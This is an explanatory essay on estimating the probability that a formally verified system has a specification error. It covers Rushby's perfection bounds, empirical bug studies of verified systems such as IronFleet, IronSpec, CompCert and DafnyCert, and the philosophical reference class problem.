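# Reference classes and unconceived hazards in estimating the probability of specification error

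## What would a probability of specification error measure?

Formal verification means proving, with machine-checked mathematics, that a program or hardware design satisfies a formal specification, which is a statement in a logical language of what the system must do. Engineers use it for systems whose failure could kill people or cost a great deal, because a proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. But the proof shows only that the system meets its specification. If the specification misstates or omits something the system needs to do in the world, the system has a specification error, and the proof will still succeed.

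Regulators who license aircraft and nuclear reactors state their safety targets as probabilities, so they have a practical reason to want a probability of specification error. Anyone estimating it has to choose a reference class, meaning the group of past systems whose record will stand in for the new one. They also have to allow for unconceived hazards, which are conditions or sequences of events that can lead to harm and that none of the assessors has thought of. But first they have to say what the number would be a probability of.

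### A shutdown controller

A controller that protects a pressure vessel in a chemical plant reads a pressure sensor ten times a second and can shut the plant down. The owners want the vessel never to burst. Jackson, in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, calls this a requirement, which is a desired relationship among things in the system's environment. Jackson uses "specification" for a description of machine behaviour that is sufficient to bring the requirement about and that mentions only things the machine and its environment share. Here those are the sensor reading and the controller's output, but not the steel. The specification might be that whenever the reading is above 80 bar, the shutdown signal is on before the next reading arrives. To conclude from this that the vessel never bursts, the engineers need assumptions about the world, for example that the sensor is accurate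 to within a bar and that the steel holds at 81 bar.

The engineers write the program, and a proof tool checks an argument that the program obeys the rule for every possible sequence of readings. This is a strong result, but it shows only that the program obeys the rule. Any of four faults can still leave the vessel in danger.

One kind of error is a wrong requirement. The engineers believed that the vessel was safe up to 100 bar, but after years of heating and cooling it bursts at 75. The specification accurately states what they asked for and the program satisfies it, but the vessel bursts before the reading reaches 80.

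A formalisation is wrong when what the engineers wrote differs from what they meant. Suppose they swap the two halves of the rule and write "if the shutdown signal is on, the reading is above 80 bar". A program that never shuts anything down satisfies that sentence, so the tool will accept the proof. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, cites an experiment called Darts, in which one such error, a sign inversion in an equation of a formal specification, survived careful review and lasted into the test phase.

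An omission leaves a specification correct but incomplete. Ours has no clause for a sensor that stops sending valid numbers, so in that case the program may do anything and the theorem still holds. A recent example of an omission comes from lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any input under a gigabyte. That theorem alone would also hold for two functions that left the data unchanged. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, a programmer describes using an AI agent to test the library with malformed input. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find that a 156-byte file could crash the part of the library that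 reads archive headers, for which nobody had written any theorems.

Last, the proof tool itself may be unsound, which means that it can accept a proof of something false.

The borders between these faults are not sharp. *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025), a post in the newsletter Computer Things, discusses some well-known informal proofs of binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The proofs treated integers as unbounded, but in many programming languages integers overflow when a sum gets too large. The post classifies this as proving the wrong property, but acknowledges that it could also be called a broken assumption. The ambiguity matters when an assessor gives each fault its own probability, because a borderline case can be counted twice or left out.

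### Correct and perfect

In *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009), John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, distinguishes "correct" software from "perfect" software. Software is correct if it meets its stated requirements, and perfect if it will never fail, however much it is used. Calling a system perfect therefore also means judging that its requirements were right. Rushby credits Bev Littlewood, of City University in London, with the idea of assigning a probability to the possibility that software is perfect.

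The controller that never shuts anything down is correct relative to the swapped rule, but useless. A system can also work despite an error in its specification. Suppose the specification omits the dead sensor, but the programmer, out of habit, made the program shut the plant down on any invalid reading. That system has a specification error and may well be perfect. Rushby mentions a milder example from his own work, in which other people found flaws in some of his specifications, but none of the flaws invalidated the theorem. The probability of specification error is therefore different from the probability of imperfection, and can be a good deal larger.

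Safety targets concern failures, so an assessor needs a route from imperfection to failure. Call each occasion on which the controller has to act a demand. For a randomly chosen demand,

P(failure) = P(failure given perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure given imperfect) × P(imperfect).

A perfect system does not fail, so the first product is zero and what remains is

P(failure) = P(failure given imperfect) × P(imperfect).

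If there is one chance in 1,000 that the controller is imperfect, and an imperfect one would fail on one demand in 50, the probability of failure on demand is 2 in 100,000. Usually nobody knows how often an imperfect controller would fail, so Rushby cautiously assumes that it would fail on every demand. P(imperfect), here 1 in 1,000, is then an upper bound on the probability of failure on demand.

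The bound is attractive because the alternatives are poor. Rushby puts the practical limit of measuring failure rates by random testing at about one in 10,000, and cites a calculation by Butler and Finelli that testing for the rates required of critical aircraft systems, around one failure in a billion hours, could take 114,000 years. Zhao adds that to be 99% sure a system will survive 100 demands, an assessor needs a probability of failure on demand of about one in 10,000, and that this probability must be ten times smaller for every tenfold increase in demands. Somebody who is 99% confident that the system is perfect can be 99% confident that it will survive any number of demands.

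Zhao uses Bayes' rule to calculate how far a proof lowers P(imperfect). As a simplified case, suppose that the proof tool never errs and that the specification never rejects a perfect program. Before the proof, the assessor is 90% confident that the program is perfect. Let f be the probability that the program is imperfect and the specification shares its mistake, so that the proof succeeds anyway. After a successful proof, the assessor's confidence should be 0.9 / (0.9 + f), which is 98.9% if f is 0.01 and 94.7% if f is 0.05. If f is 0.1, every imperfect program would pass, and confidence stays at 90%. Under these assumptions, any doubt that remains after the proof is doubt about the specification. In Zhao's full formula, the specification may also be too strict and reject perfect programs. A successful proof can then lower confidence, because a bad program may be more likely to pass than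 a good one.

### A frequency or a confidence

There are two sorts of uncertainty here, and Rushby explains them with a coin. Nobody can predict the next toss, even of a coin known to be fair; this is uncertainty in the world, and it does not shrink. Whether the coin is fair is another matter. That is uncertainty about the world, and somebody who tosses the coin many times will reduce it. (The technical words are aleatory and epistemic.)

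In *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2009) apply the coin analogy to a single program by asking the reader to imagine all the programs that comparable engineering processes might have produced for the same problem. The fraction of those programs that would be imperfect corresponds to the coin's bias, and developing one actual program corresponds to a toss. The fraction depends on the difficulty of the problem and the quality of the process. An assessor does not know the fraction, but can hold beliefs about it and revise them using the record of similar systems. Most of the mathematics deals with these beliefs and their revision.

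Zhao points out that people also use "probability of perfection" to mean confidence that a single program is perfect. The controller on the bench is either perfect or it isn't, so an assessor who gives it 99% is expressing confidence in that program. On the population reading, it makes sense to be 90% sure that no more than one program in 1,000 is imperfect. The single-system reading doesn't allow a statement of this kind because, as Zhao argues, confidence in one's confidence has no meaning.

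The choice between the two readings affects what counts as evidence. The history of sister systems is evidence about the fraction, while a close reading of this specification is evidence about this particular system. An assessor who knows nothing that sets the new system apart will apply the average of their beliefs about the fraction to it, so the two readings will give the same figure. An assessor who has just found a swapped implication in the specification will not apply that average, however good the fraction is.

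To calculate P(failure), the assessor multiplies the probability that the program is imperfect by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. Both factors are uncertain, and multiplying their average values is valid only if the assessor's beliefs about them are independent. An assessor who thinks that sloppy processes produce more imperfect programs, and also worse ones, would understate the risk by multiplying the averages. Setting the probability of failure given imperfection to 1 avoids this problem but makes the estimate pessimistic.

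### Rushby's budget

Rushby does propose figures. He considers a system with two channels, either of which can make things safe: a complex one that engineers have tested to a probability of failure of 10^-4, and a simple one that they have formally verified. Two ordinary channels tend to fail together because some demands are hard for both, so one cannot simply multiply their failure rates. But imperfection is a property of the verified channel as a whole. Once the complex channel's probability of failure and the verified channel's probability of imperfection are known, a failure of the complex channel on a given demand therefore gives no information about whether the verified channel is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby show that the product of these two probabilities is then a safe upper bound on the system's probability of failure. If the verified channel's probability of imperfection is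 also 10^-4, the bound is 10^-8.

Rushby would allocate most of that second 10^-4 to wrong formalisation and incompleteness, and a small part, say 10^-5, to the proof tool. He thinks an assessor could feasibly arrive at a figure on the order of 10^-4 for the formal statements, a similar one for incompleteness, and 10^-5 or less for the prover. These sum to about twice the 10^-4 allowed, but "on the order of" is loose enough to permit that. He allocates nothing to inconsistent specifications, from which anything follows, because engineers can rule them out by exhibiting a model that satisfies the axioms.

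He says he can suggest only the relative weight of each fault's contribution, not a specific figure, and that the ranking, with wrong formalisation first and the prover last, comes from "personal experience". The absolute figures depend on work that the assessor would have to see done. Engineers would have to challenge the specification by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it, looking for counterexamples to things that ought not to, and running it where it is executable. They would also have to test the finished program, and either use a prover with a small trusted core or check its proofs with independent checkers. These steps are sensible, but they don't measure the probability of error, and he gives no count of specifications that went through such challenges and turned out right or wrong. The figures also depend on the target. In the report with Littlewood, the worked example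 has a tested channel at 10^-3, the verified channel gets 10^-3 to match, and the prover's share rises to 10^-4. It seems fair to read the budget as a statement of what the verified channel has to achieve, together with an expert's opinion that it could.

The ranking has support from other practitioners. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz and Kumar that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Rushby likewise knew of no false theorem that had come into wider use.

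The prover's 10^-5 looks harder to defend after the summer of 2026. On 22 July Lean's developers fixed a bug that let hostile code make the kernel, the core on which every Lean proof depends, accept any theorem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug was of little practical use to an attacker, but six days later the developers fixed a worse one, which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes as exploitable even under the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. A third release in August brought several more fixes, and nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted one of the false proofs that prompted it, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). All of these exploits used input that somebody had built to get a false proof past the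 kernel. Rushby's ranking therefore probably still holds for engineers proving their own software in good faith, but when a proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat, the absence of past accidents is not enough to justify 10^-5.

The sum leaves out wrong requirements, although Rushby says they seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He excludes them because a simple backup channel takes its requirements directly from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is acceptably safe. A mistake there would discredit far more than the software, so he treats it as outside the scope of formal verification. Zhao makes a similar exclusion by assuming that the engineers have the right problem in mind.

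This division of labour is reasonable, but the risk still has to be counted somewhere. Littlewood and Rushby count it in a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a shared misunderstanding of what the system is for. With C at 10^-5 and each channel at 10^-3, they get about 1.1 × 10^-5 for the whole system, and roughly nine tenths of that is C. Improving both channels to 10^-4 would barely change the total. Their value for C relies on the practice of British assessors, who commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below 10^-4 or 10^-5. That limit restrains optimistic claims, but it is not evidence that a given system is as good as the limit.

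Omissions can also fall on either side of that line. Rushby uses "incompleteness" mostly for the gap between what the engineers analysed and what actually runs, such as hand-translated code, finite-precision arithmetic, and aspects that fall between two tools. The archive reader in lean-zip would count. So would a missing clause about dead sensors, if our engineers knew about them and forgot to write it. If nobody thought of dead sensors, the omission is in the requirements, and it counts towards C instead of the budget.

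A probability of specification error would have to include the wrong requirements that Rushby leaves out, along with the wrong formalisations and many of the omissions that he counts, but exclude errors in the prover. None of his figures measures this. Apart from an expert's judgement, the obvious source for such a figure is the record of systems that people verified and later found to be faulty. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, for example, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three such systems. It is unclear whether a figure from any source would cover hazards that nobody listed, since engineers can challenge a specification only with the theorems that occur to them.

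## How often have formally verified systems turned out to have wrong specifications?

Of the 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified distributed systems, only two were in the specifications. Three were in the verification tools, and the other eleven were in or around the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) incorrectly describes all 16 as bugs in "formal specifications and proofs".

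The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, are research prototypes that keep data consistent across several servers, totalling about 108,000 lines. The University of Washington team read the code and the specifications, and ran the servers while a testing tool duplicated packets and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. After more than eight months they had found no mistakes in the protocols themselves. Such mistakes are common even in mature unverified systems, so the proofs seem to have prevented the kinds of error they covered.

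### A faulty server that passed

The specification error in IronFleet is the clearest of the 16 bugs to follow, because the team built a faulty program to demonstrate it.

IronFleet's library makes several servers behave like one, and its developers supplied a counter as an application. If a client sends the request "add one", a second copy may well arrive, because networks sometimes deliver a packet twice and a client that gets no reply will send its request again. Libraries of this kind usually number each client's requests and ignore any they have already handled. IronFleet's library ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to.

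Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to turn this feature off, and the patched server still passed verification. On that server, a duplicated "add one" request could raise the counter by two, and the theorem would still be true because the specification allows a server to carry out the same request twice.

The developers agreed that the specification did not require each request to be handled exactly once, but they did not agree that this was a bug. They replied that they had known about the gap and that an application could filter out repeated requests itself. As they understood the property they set out to prove, it did not include this requirement, and they added a comment to the source code saying so. Whether a known gap like this is a specification error depends on whether applications rely on the library to handle each request exactly once, and Fonseca's team argue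 that they generally do.

The other specification error was in a sample client for Chapar. In the client, one user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, and anyone who can see the message should also be able to see the photo. The client's assertion checked for the message instead of the photo. Since the assertion ran only if the message was there, it could never fail.

Neither error made the systems as shipped give a wrong answer. Several of the shim bugs did, and it is debatable whether those are specification errors too. For example, Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat packets. One could call this a bug in unverified code, but the team's definition of a specification includes assumptions about the environment, and they trace all eleven shim bugs to a difference between what the verified code required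 and what it got. One of the eleven was a crash in code generated from the verified program itself. The specification set no limit on memory use, and the code ran out of stack memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind.

Two of the three systems had a specification error on the narrow definition, and all three did on the wide one. Someone who accepts the IronFleet developers' reply and thinks a sample client doesn't count would say that none did.

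### Other searches

Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, in *IronSpec* (2024), looked only for specification errors. They examined six open-source systems verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The systems included an encryption library from Amazon Web Services and a SAT solver, a program that solves logical puzzles. They found ten errors, at least one in each system, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten.

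Their simplest tool flags inputs and outputs that a specification fails to constrain. Their example is a sorting routine whose specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, so the specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. These flags helped them find five of the ten errors, in three of the systems. In the AWS library, a program that "encrypted" every message as a single zero byte would have passed verification.

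The researchers confirmed four of those five errors within an hour of each being flagged, so it seems unlikely that anyone had searched these specifications hard before. The program itself appeared to be correct in all five cases, but that is not always so. Goldweber and colleagues mention Notional Finance, which found in January 2022 that a verified program already handling money on a blockchain would let someone spend the same funds twice. Part of the program's specification was vacuous, meaning that it was true no matter what the program did.

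Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year on one C library that AWS uses for basic data structures (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). AWS engineers had written 169 small proofs for it, each covering one function, and checked them with bounded model checking, which examines every possible execution up to some size limit. The researchers, who did not work for AWS, translated all 169 for a different verifier. They list seven bugs, six in the specifications and one in the code. According to the project's history, at least three of the specification errors had been there for two years or more.

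One of the six concerns a function that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and reports an error if the product is too big to store. The engineers wanted to prove that it reports an error only when the multiplication overflows, but their assertion tested whether adding the two numbers would overflow. To save running time, they had restricted the first number to two values, 0 and the largest 64-bit number, M. When the first number is M, multiplication overflows if the second number is at least 2, and addition overflows if it is at least 1. So the assertion holds whenever a correct function reports an error, and the proof succeeds. It would also succeed for a function that wrongly reports an error for M × 1, or one that gets 3 × 5 wrong.

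AWS replaced the assertion with the verifier's built-in overflow test. But when AWS compiles the library for that verifier, it also replaces the multiplication function with a call to the same test. As Priya and colleagues point out, the new proof therefore doesn't check any code that actually runs.

They found two of the oldest errors by changing one assumption. They had first modelled memory requests as always succeeding, and when they allowed these requests to fail, some of the proofs broke and exposed the errors. Their report prompted AWS to review all its proofs made with that verifier, and the review found numerous other problems, none of which are in the count of six. They write of their own search that "we do not know what bugs remain".

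CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has had far more scrutiny than any of these. Its correctness theorem depends on formal models of the C language and of each processor, and any of these models can be wrong. Goldweber and colleagues cite a study of compilers by Yang and others that found two bugs in CompCert caused by underspecification. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) mentions an error in the model of the PowerPC processor, which put no limit on the width of a field that holds a constant inside an instruction. A compiler can be correct relative to that model and still produce a constant too large for the actual field.

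Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what CompCert's proof takes on trust and how each item could let wrong code through, but they did not count errors. The proof assistant, Coq, has had about one critical bug a year, but they think it very unlikely that CompCert's designers would exploit one by accident. They worry more about places where the proof meets ordinary code. For example, if a developer declares in Coq that an outside function always returns at least 3, but it returns 0, then a test of this will be provably true in Coq and false in the compiled program. The official version of CompCert contains no such assumptions about outside functions. Their absence is useful evidence, but only about one kind of error in one system.

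The best-known figures for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, count bugs in its code. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Yongwang Zhao, 2015, not the Zhao who wrote on the probability of perfection) reports 160 bugs in 8,700 lines of C. The developers found 16 of them in testing and 144 while verifying the code. The bugs found during verification are evidence for its value, but the figures don't show whether the specification was right. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the kernel's 600 lines of assembly code were correct, and the theorem would still be valid if any of those assumptions were false.

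Specification errors can arise from incomplete documentation. Baumann, Beckert and colleagues verified core parts of PikeOS, a kernel used in aircraft, and concluded in *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) that writing the specification was a bigger obstacle than proving that the code met it. The documentation left out a lot. For example, the manual describes a call that changes the priority of a running task and returns the old priority, but another task can interrupt the call and change the priority before it returns, so the returned value may not be the one the caller expects. Engineers can fill such gaps by reading the code, but Baumann and colleagues warn that this risks copying the code's mistakes into the specification. The proof then succeeds even though the program is wrong, which is the worst case for an assessor.

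Two older pieces of evidence are harder to use. One is the sign inversion that survived review in the Darts experiment, which shows that careful reviewers can miss an error, but a single case can't show how often they do. The other is a finding that most specifications in the notation Z contained flaws that machine analysis revealed. But engineers generally wrote Z specifications for other people to read, without proving a program against them. Attempting a proof would have exposed some of the flaws, so the finding probably overstates the problem for verified systems.

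### Damaging the program on purpose

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) tests a specification by changing the program and keeping the specification fixed. The tool makes one small change at a time, such as deleting a statement or replacing "less than" with "at most", and runs the verifier on each altered program, or mutant. If the specification is good, most mutants should fail verification.

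In the pressure controller with the swapped rule, "if the shutdown signal is on, the reading is above 80 bar", the tool might delete the statement that turns the signal on. The mutant would still verify, which should alert the engineers that nothing in the specification requires a shutdown. A surviving mutant isn't proof of a problem, though, because some changes don't affect what a program does.

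The researchers ran the tool on 794 Dafny programs and produced 118,458 mutants. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of its mutants. About 30,000 survived, too many to read, so the researchers picked 24 files at random and spent eight hours on the 284 surviving mutants in methods that had a postcondition. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program and 50 were inconclusive. The remaining 77 pointed to five weak specifications, each in a different file. One, for a routine that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but did not require it to contain the new value, so a routine that did nothing would pass.

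Five files in 24 is 21%, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 42%. Language models had written four of the five weak specifications, so only one is evidence about human work. The 82% depends on which changes the tool makes, and one surviving mutant can be enough to reveal a serious gap, so the figure does not measure correctness.

Goldweber's team had earlier done the reverse, making the specification stricter and checking whether the original program still verified. If it does, the program does something the specification doesn't require, and a person has to decide whether it should. Amaral and colleagues credit this technique with finding two of the errors in that study.

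Both methods need someone to judge the results. Silva and colleagues removed most of that judgement by adopting a stricter definition. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one output for some permitted input.

The tool DafnyCert tries to prove that a method's specification is strong by writing a small program that calls the method twice with the same input and asserts that the two outputs are equal. To check the assertion, Dafny's verifier uses only the method's specification, not its code. If the assertion verifies, the specification alone determines the output. If it fails, the tool looks for a mutant of the method that meets the specification and an input on which the mutant and the original give different outputs. Anyone can check the result by running Dafny.

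One example is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a mutated version that always returns 0 also passes verification.

They applied this to 3,910 methods from two collections of benchmark problems and obtained a certificate for every one, 3,323 weak and 587 strong. The 85% that were weak is not an estimate for real systems, because language models wrote these specifications and the makers of the larger collection had asked for a deliberately weak one for every problem.

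A more useful result is that human readers missed up to 37% of the weak specifications in the smaller collection, of 218 methods, even though these were short, self-contained exercises. People had already labelled each specification according to whether it captured the task, and they had passed 19 of the 51 that DafnyCert certified as weak. The share they missed may be lower than 37% because some tasks may have more than one acceptable answer, in which case a weak specification can be right.

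A strong specification can also be wrong. In one case, people had marked a specification as weak, but DafnyCert certified it as strong. On inspection, the specification did fix a single output for every input, but not the output the task called for.

### Ten systems out of eleven

The table sets out the counts on the narrow definition.

| Who looked | What they examined | Specification errors | Share affected |
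|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 3 distributed systems, about 108,000 lines | 2 | 2 of 3 systems (67%) |
| Goldweber and colleagues | 6 systems in Dafny | 10 | 6 of 6 systems (100%) |
| Priya and colleagues | 1 library, 169 proofs | 6 | 1 of 1 system |
| Yang and others | CompCert | 2 | 1 of 1 system |
| Amaral and colleagues | 24 files, 1,205 lines | 5 | 5 of 24 files (21%) |
| Silva and colleagues | 3,910 benchmark methods | 3,323 weak | 85% of methods |

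The top four rows cover eleven whole systems, of which ten (91%) were affected. The exception, Verdi, had eight shim bugs. It would be a mistake to use 91% as the probability that the next verified system has a specification error.

These systems are not a random sample. Goldweber's tools work on Dafny, so all six of those systems are written in Dafny, and all have public source code. CompCert is in the table because somebody found bugs in it, and a researcher who searched a system and found nothing would have had less to publish. Even if the six Dafny systems had been drawn at random, all six would have wrong specifications one time in twenty if the true share of such systems were 61%.

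Systems that nobody has examined are a bigger problem. Suppose there are 200 verified systems and researchers have searched only these eleven for errors. The other 189 look clean from outside. If they are all clean, the share with errors is 5%, and if they all have errors, it is 99.5%. The record alone doesn't show where in that range the true share lies. The AWS library would have counted as clean for at least two years while it contained three of the errors now in the table.

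The reported share of systems with errors also depends on how thorough the search was. If a share q of systems have an error, and a search finds an existing error with probability d, the expected reported share is q × d. A reported share of 30% implies a true share of 30% if the search is perfect, but 60% if it finds only half of the errors. None of these studies measured d for its own search. The human labels in the DafnyCert study suggest that d could be as low as 63% for people reading short specifications. Two earlier groups of researchers had missed one of the four weak specifications written by language models in the MutDafny sample.

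One could measure d by planting errors and counting how many the searchers find. Goldweber's team tested their tools on eight specifications with planted errors, but planted errors may be easier to find than those experts make by accident.

It is also unclear what to count. The MutDafny sample has one weak specification for every 241 lines. At that rate, the AWS library, with over 20,000 lines, would have more than 80, but a year's search found six. Dividing those six by the 169 proofs would not give the share of faulty proofs, because some of the errors were in definitions that several proofs use.

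Counting the systems that have errors doesn't account for how many specifications each system contains. Suppose each specification has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A system with ten specifications has a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a system with 169 has an 82% chance. So nearly every large system could have an error even if engineers get the great majority of individual specifications right.

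The counts overstate the risk of failure in one way and understate it in another. They include errors that did no harm, such as the two found by Fonseca's team, but leave out nearly all wrong requirements, because the searchers compared specifications with programs, with other specifications, or with what the writers had meant. If the engineers who specified the pressure controller are wrong about how much pressure the vessel can stand, no mutant will reveal the mistake, and the engineers will confirm that the specification is what they intended.

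## Which past systems should a new system be compared with?

Researchers have looked for specification errors in verified systems that do jobs such as keeping data consistent across servers, encrypting messages and compiling C, but none of these systems shuts down a chemical plant. To estimate the probability of a specification error in the pressure controller, an assessor has to decide which past systems are similar enough to count, and the estimate can change a great deal depending on that choice. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Littlewood and Rushby's imaginary population of programs that comparable engineering processes might have produced has the same problem, because someone has to decide which processes are comparable.

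The controller belongs to at least four classes: safety-critical software, verified software, systems that shut down plants, and systems made by the same team. Suppose researchers had thoroughly searched every past system in these classes, with the results below. The figures are invented, and for simplicity all the verified systems are safety-critical.

| Class | Past systems | With an error | Share |
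|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical software | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Verified software | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Shutdown controllers | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| This team's products | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The team's four products are among the 200 verified systems, and nobody has verified a shutdown controller before. Most safety-critical programs have no formal specification, so the researchers could only count errors in their written requirements, which is a compromise. Even ignoring that compromise, the table supports four different estimates, from 0% to 40%.

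### English people in Madeira

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, Venn pointed out that any individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. One of his examples is John Smith, an Englishman with consumption. Venn supposes, using figures he admits are fanciful, that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both statistics could be true, but they support opposite advice about whether Smith should go there.

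Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, objects that narrowness and reliable statistics are conflicting aims, since a narrower class usually contains fewer cases.

The team's own products are the narrowest class in the table, but there are only four of them. Even if half of this team's specifications were wrong, there would be a one in sixteen chance of finding no errors in these four. Most assessors would reject that class as unreliable, and would then have to decide how large a margin of error to accept. At the usual 95% level, the share of wrong specifications is known to within about 9 percentage points for shutdown controllers, 5.5 points for verified software and 3 points for safety-critical software. If the assessor accepts a margin of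 10 points, verified software and shutdown controllers both qualify, and neither class contains the other, so there is no single narrowest class. With a limit of 6 points, verified software is the narrowest class that qualifies, and the estimate is 20%. With a limit of 4 points, only safety-critical software qualifies, and the estimate is 40%. Tightening the limit from 6 points to 4 therefore doubles the estimate without any new information about the controller.

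Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, objects to Reichenbach's rule because reliability is a matter of degree and there may be no single narrowest class. Reichenbach would have accepted some of this. According to Salmon, he held that probability applies literally only to long sequences of events, that the probability of a single event is a "fictitious" extension of the idea, and that practical considerations often dictate the choice of class. These views give little help to a regulator deciding whether to license one controller.

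### Other meanings of probability

Venn and Reichenbach both thought of probabilities as frequencies, and many philosophers have treated the reference class problem as a reason to define probability differently. Hájek argues that changing the definition doesn't solve the problem.

He separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The first is whether *the* probability that this specification is wrong exists and, if so, what determines it. The second is which of the available figures someone should rely on when deciding what to believe or do.

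The classical theory defines a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases. An assessor who lists the cases as "right" and "wrong" gets a probability of one half for an error, while one who lists "right", "misstated" and "incomplete" gets two thirds. Changing the list of cases changes the estimate, as changing the reference class does.

On the logical theory, which Rudolf Carnap developed, a probability measures how strongly some evidence supports a hypothesis. The evidence takes the place of the reference class, and Carnap advised using all the evidence one has. Even then, the degree of support depends on which formal language describes the evidence and on how quickly beliefs should follow observed frequencies. Carnap used a parameter to set how quickly they do, and logic alone does not fix its value.

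A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but it is difficult to say what the set-up is here. It could be "engineers writing specifications", or "these engineers, working from this manual, in the month before the deadline". Salmon remarks that everything he says about choosing a reference class also applies to specifying the set-up. *The propensity theory* (2007), from the same journal issue as Hájek's article, proposes to avoid this problem by restating the theory in terms of causal models. For the controller, that would require a causal model of how engineers come to write wrong specifications that is good enough to give probabilities.

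This leaves the subjective theory, on which probabilities are degrees of belief. In its most permissive form, it requires only that a person's beliefs obey the laws of probability. One assessor can give the controller a 0.1% chance of a specification error and another 60%, and neither has made a mistake. This version avoids the reference class problem, but Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory theories" because they leave it obscure why anyone should use probability to guide their actions. To make the theory more useful, its supporters add constraints, for example that beliefs should match known frequencies or known objective chances. But then the assessor has to choose which frequency to use, so the reference class problem returns. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that in medicine, too, calling a patient's probability a degree of belief leaves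 open which facts should constrain it.

Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem can be dissolved. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as P(A and B) / P(B). He would start with conditional probabilities instead and treat every probability as relative to some condition. The chance of an error is then 20% given that a system is verified and 30% given that it is a shutdown controller. These figures don't conflict, just as a train's speed relative to the ground doesn't conflict with its speed relative to another train. On his view, there is no further, unconditional probability of an error.

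This seems right to me as a piece of bookkeeping,

 a regulator might reply, but I still have to license this controller or refuse. Hájek concedes the point. The epistemological problem remains, because every condition in the table is true of the controller and the regulator has to act on one figure. Using everything known about the controller as the condition would be ideal in principle, but as Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) note about a similar case in life insurance, that leaves too few examples to count.

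### Dividing only where it matters

Salmon's rule is to use the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous for some outcome if no way of dividing it changes how often the outcome occurs. To estimate whether John Smith will be alive in ten years, one should narrow the class by age, occupation and illness, because death rates vary with them. Narrowing it by eye colour or licence plate would discard data without changing the death rate.

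An assessor following this rule might start with safety-critical software, where the share is 40%. The share is 20% for verified systems and 30% for shutdown controllers, so both features are relevant. The rule therefore requires the assessor to divide by both, but no past system is a verified shutdown controller. Shalizi, a statistician, restates Salmon's idea in modern terms, saying that two combinations of features belong in the same group if the outcome is equally probable given either. Nobody can apply this definition to a combination that has never occurred.

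The team's relevance is harder to judge. If its true error rate were 20%, the same as for verified software in general, it would still produce four clean specifications in a row 41% of the time. Salmon advises against narrowing a class unless one knows of a relevant way to do it, so he would presumably not narrow the class by team.

He admits that his rule can produce ties. In his example, somebody draws balls from an urn, and red comes up in a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered ones. Both classes may be perfectly homogeneous, but only the second draw belongs to both.

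Salmon (1977), in *Objectively Homogeneous Reference Classes*, requires that the class have no relevant division, known or unknown. He has to restrict which divisions count, because otherwise one could divide the systems into those with errors and those without. He also excludes divisions based on later records of the outcome, so an assessor could not single out "systems whose specification somebody later corrected".

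Salmon's most convincing examples of homogeneous classes come from physics. As far as physicists know, nothing about a radioactive atom shows in advance when it will decay. But a mistake in a finished specification, such as swapping the two halves of a rule, is already on the page, and a careful enough reader could see it. So it is hard to see how a class of finished specifications could be objectively homogeneous unless all of them were wrong or none were. According to *Objective homogeneity relativized*, Salmon later considered the objection that the same is true of every class. In practice an assessor has to settle for what Salmon calls epistemic homogeneity, meaning that the class probably could be divided but nobody knows how.

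### Gatecrashers and Texans

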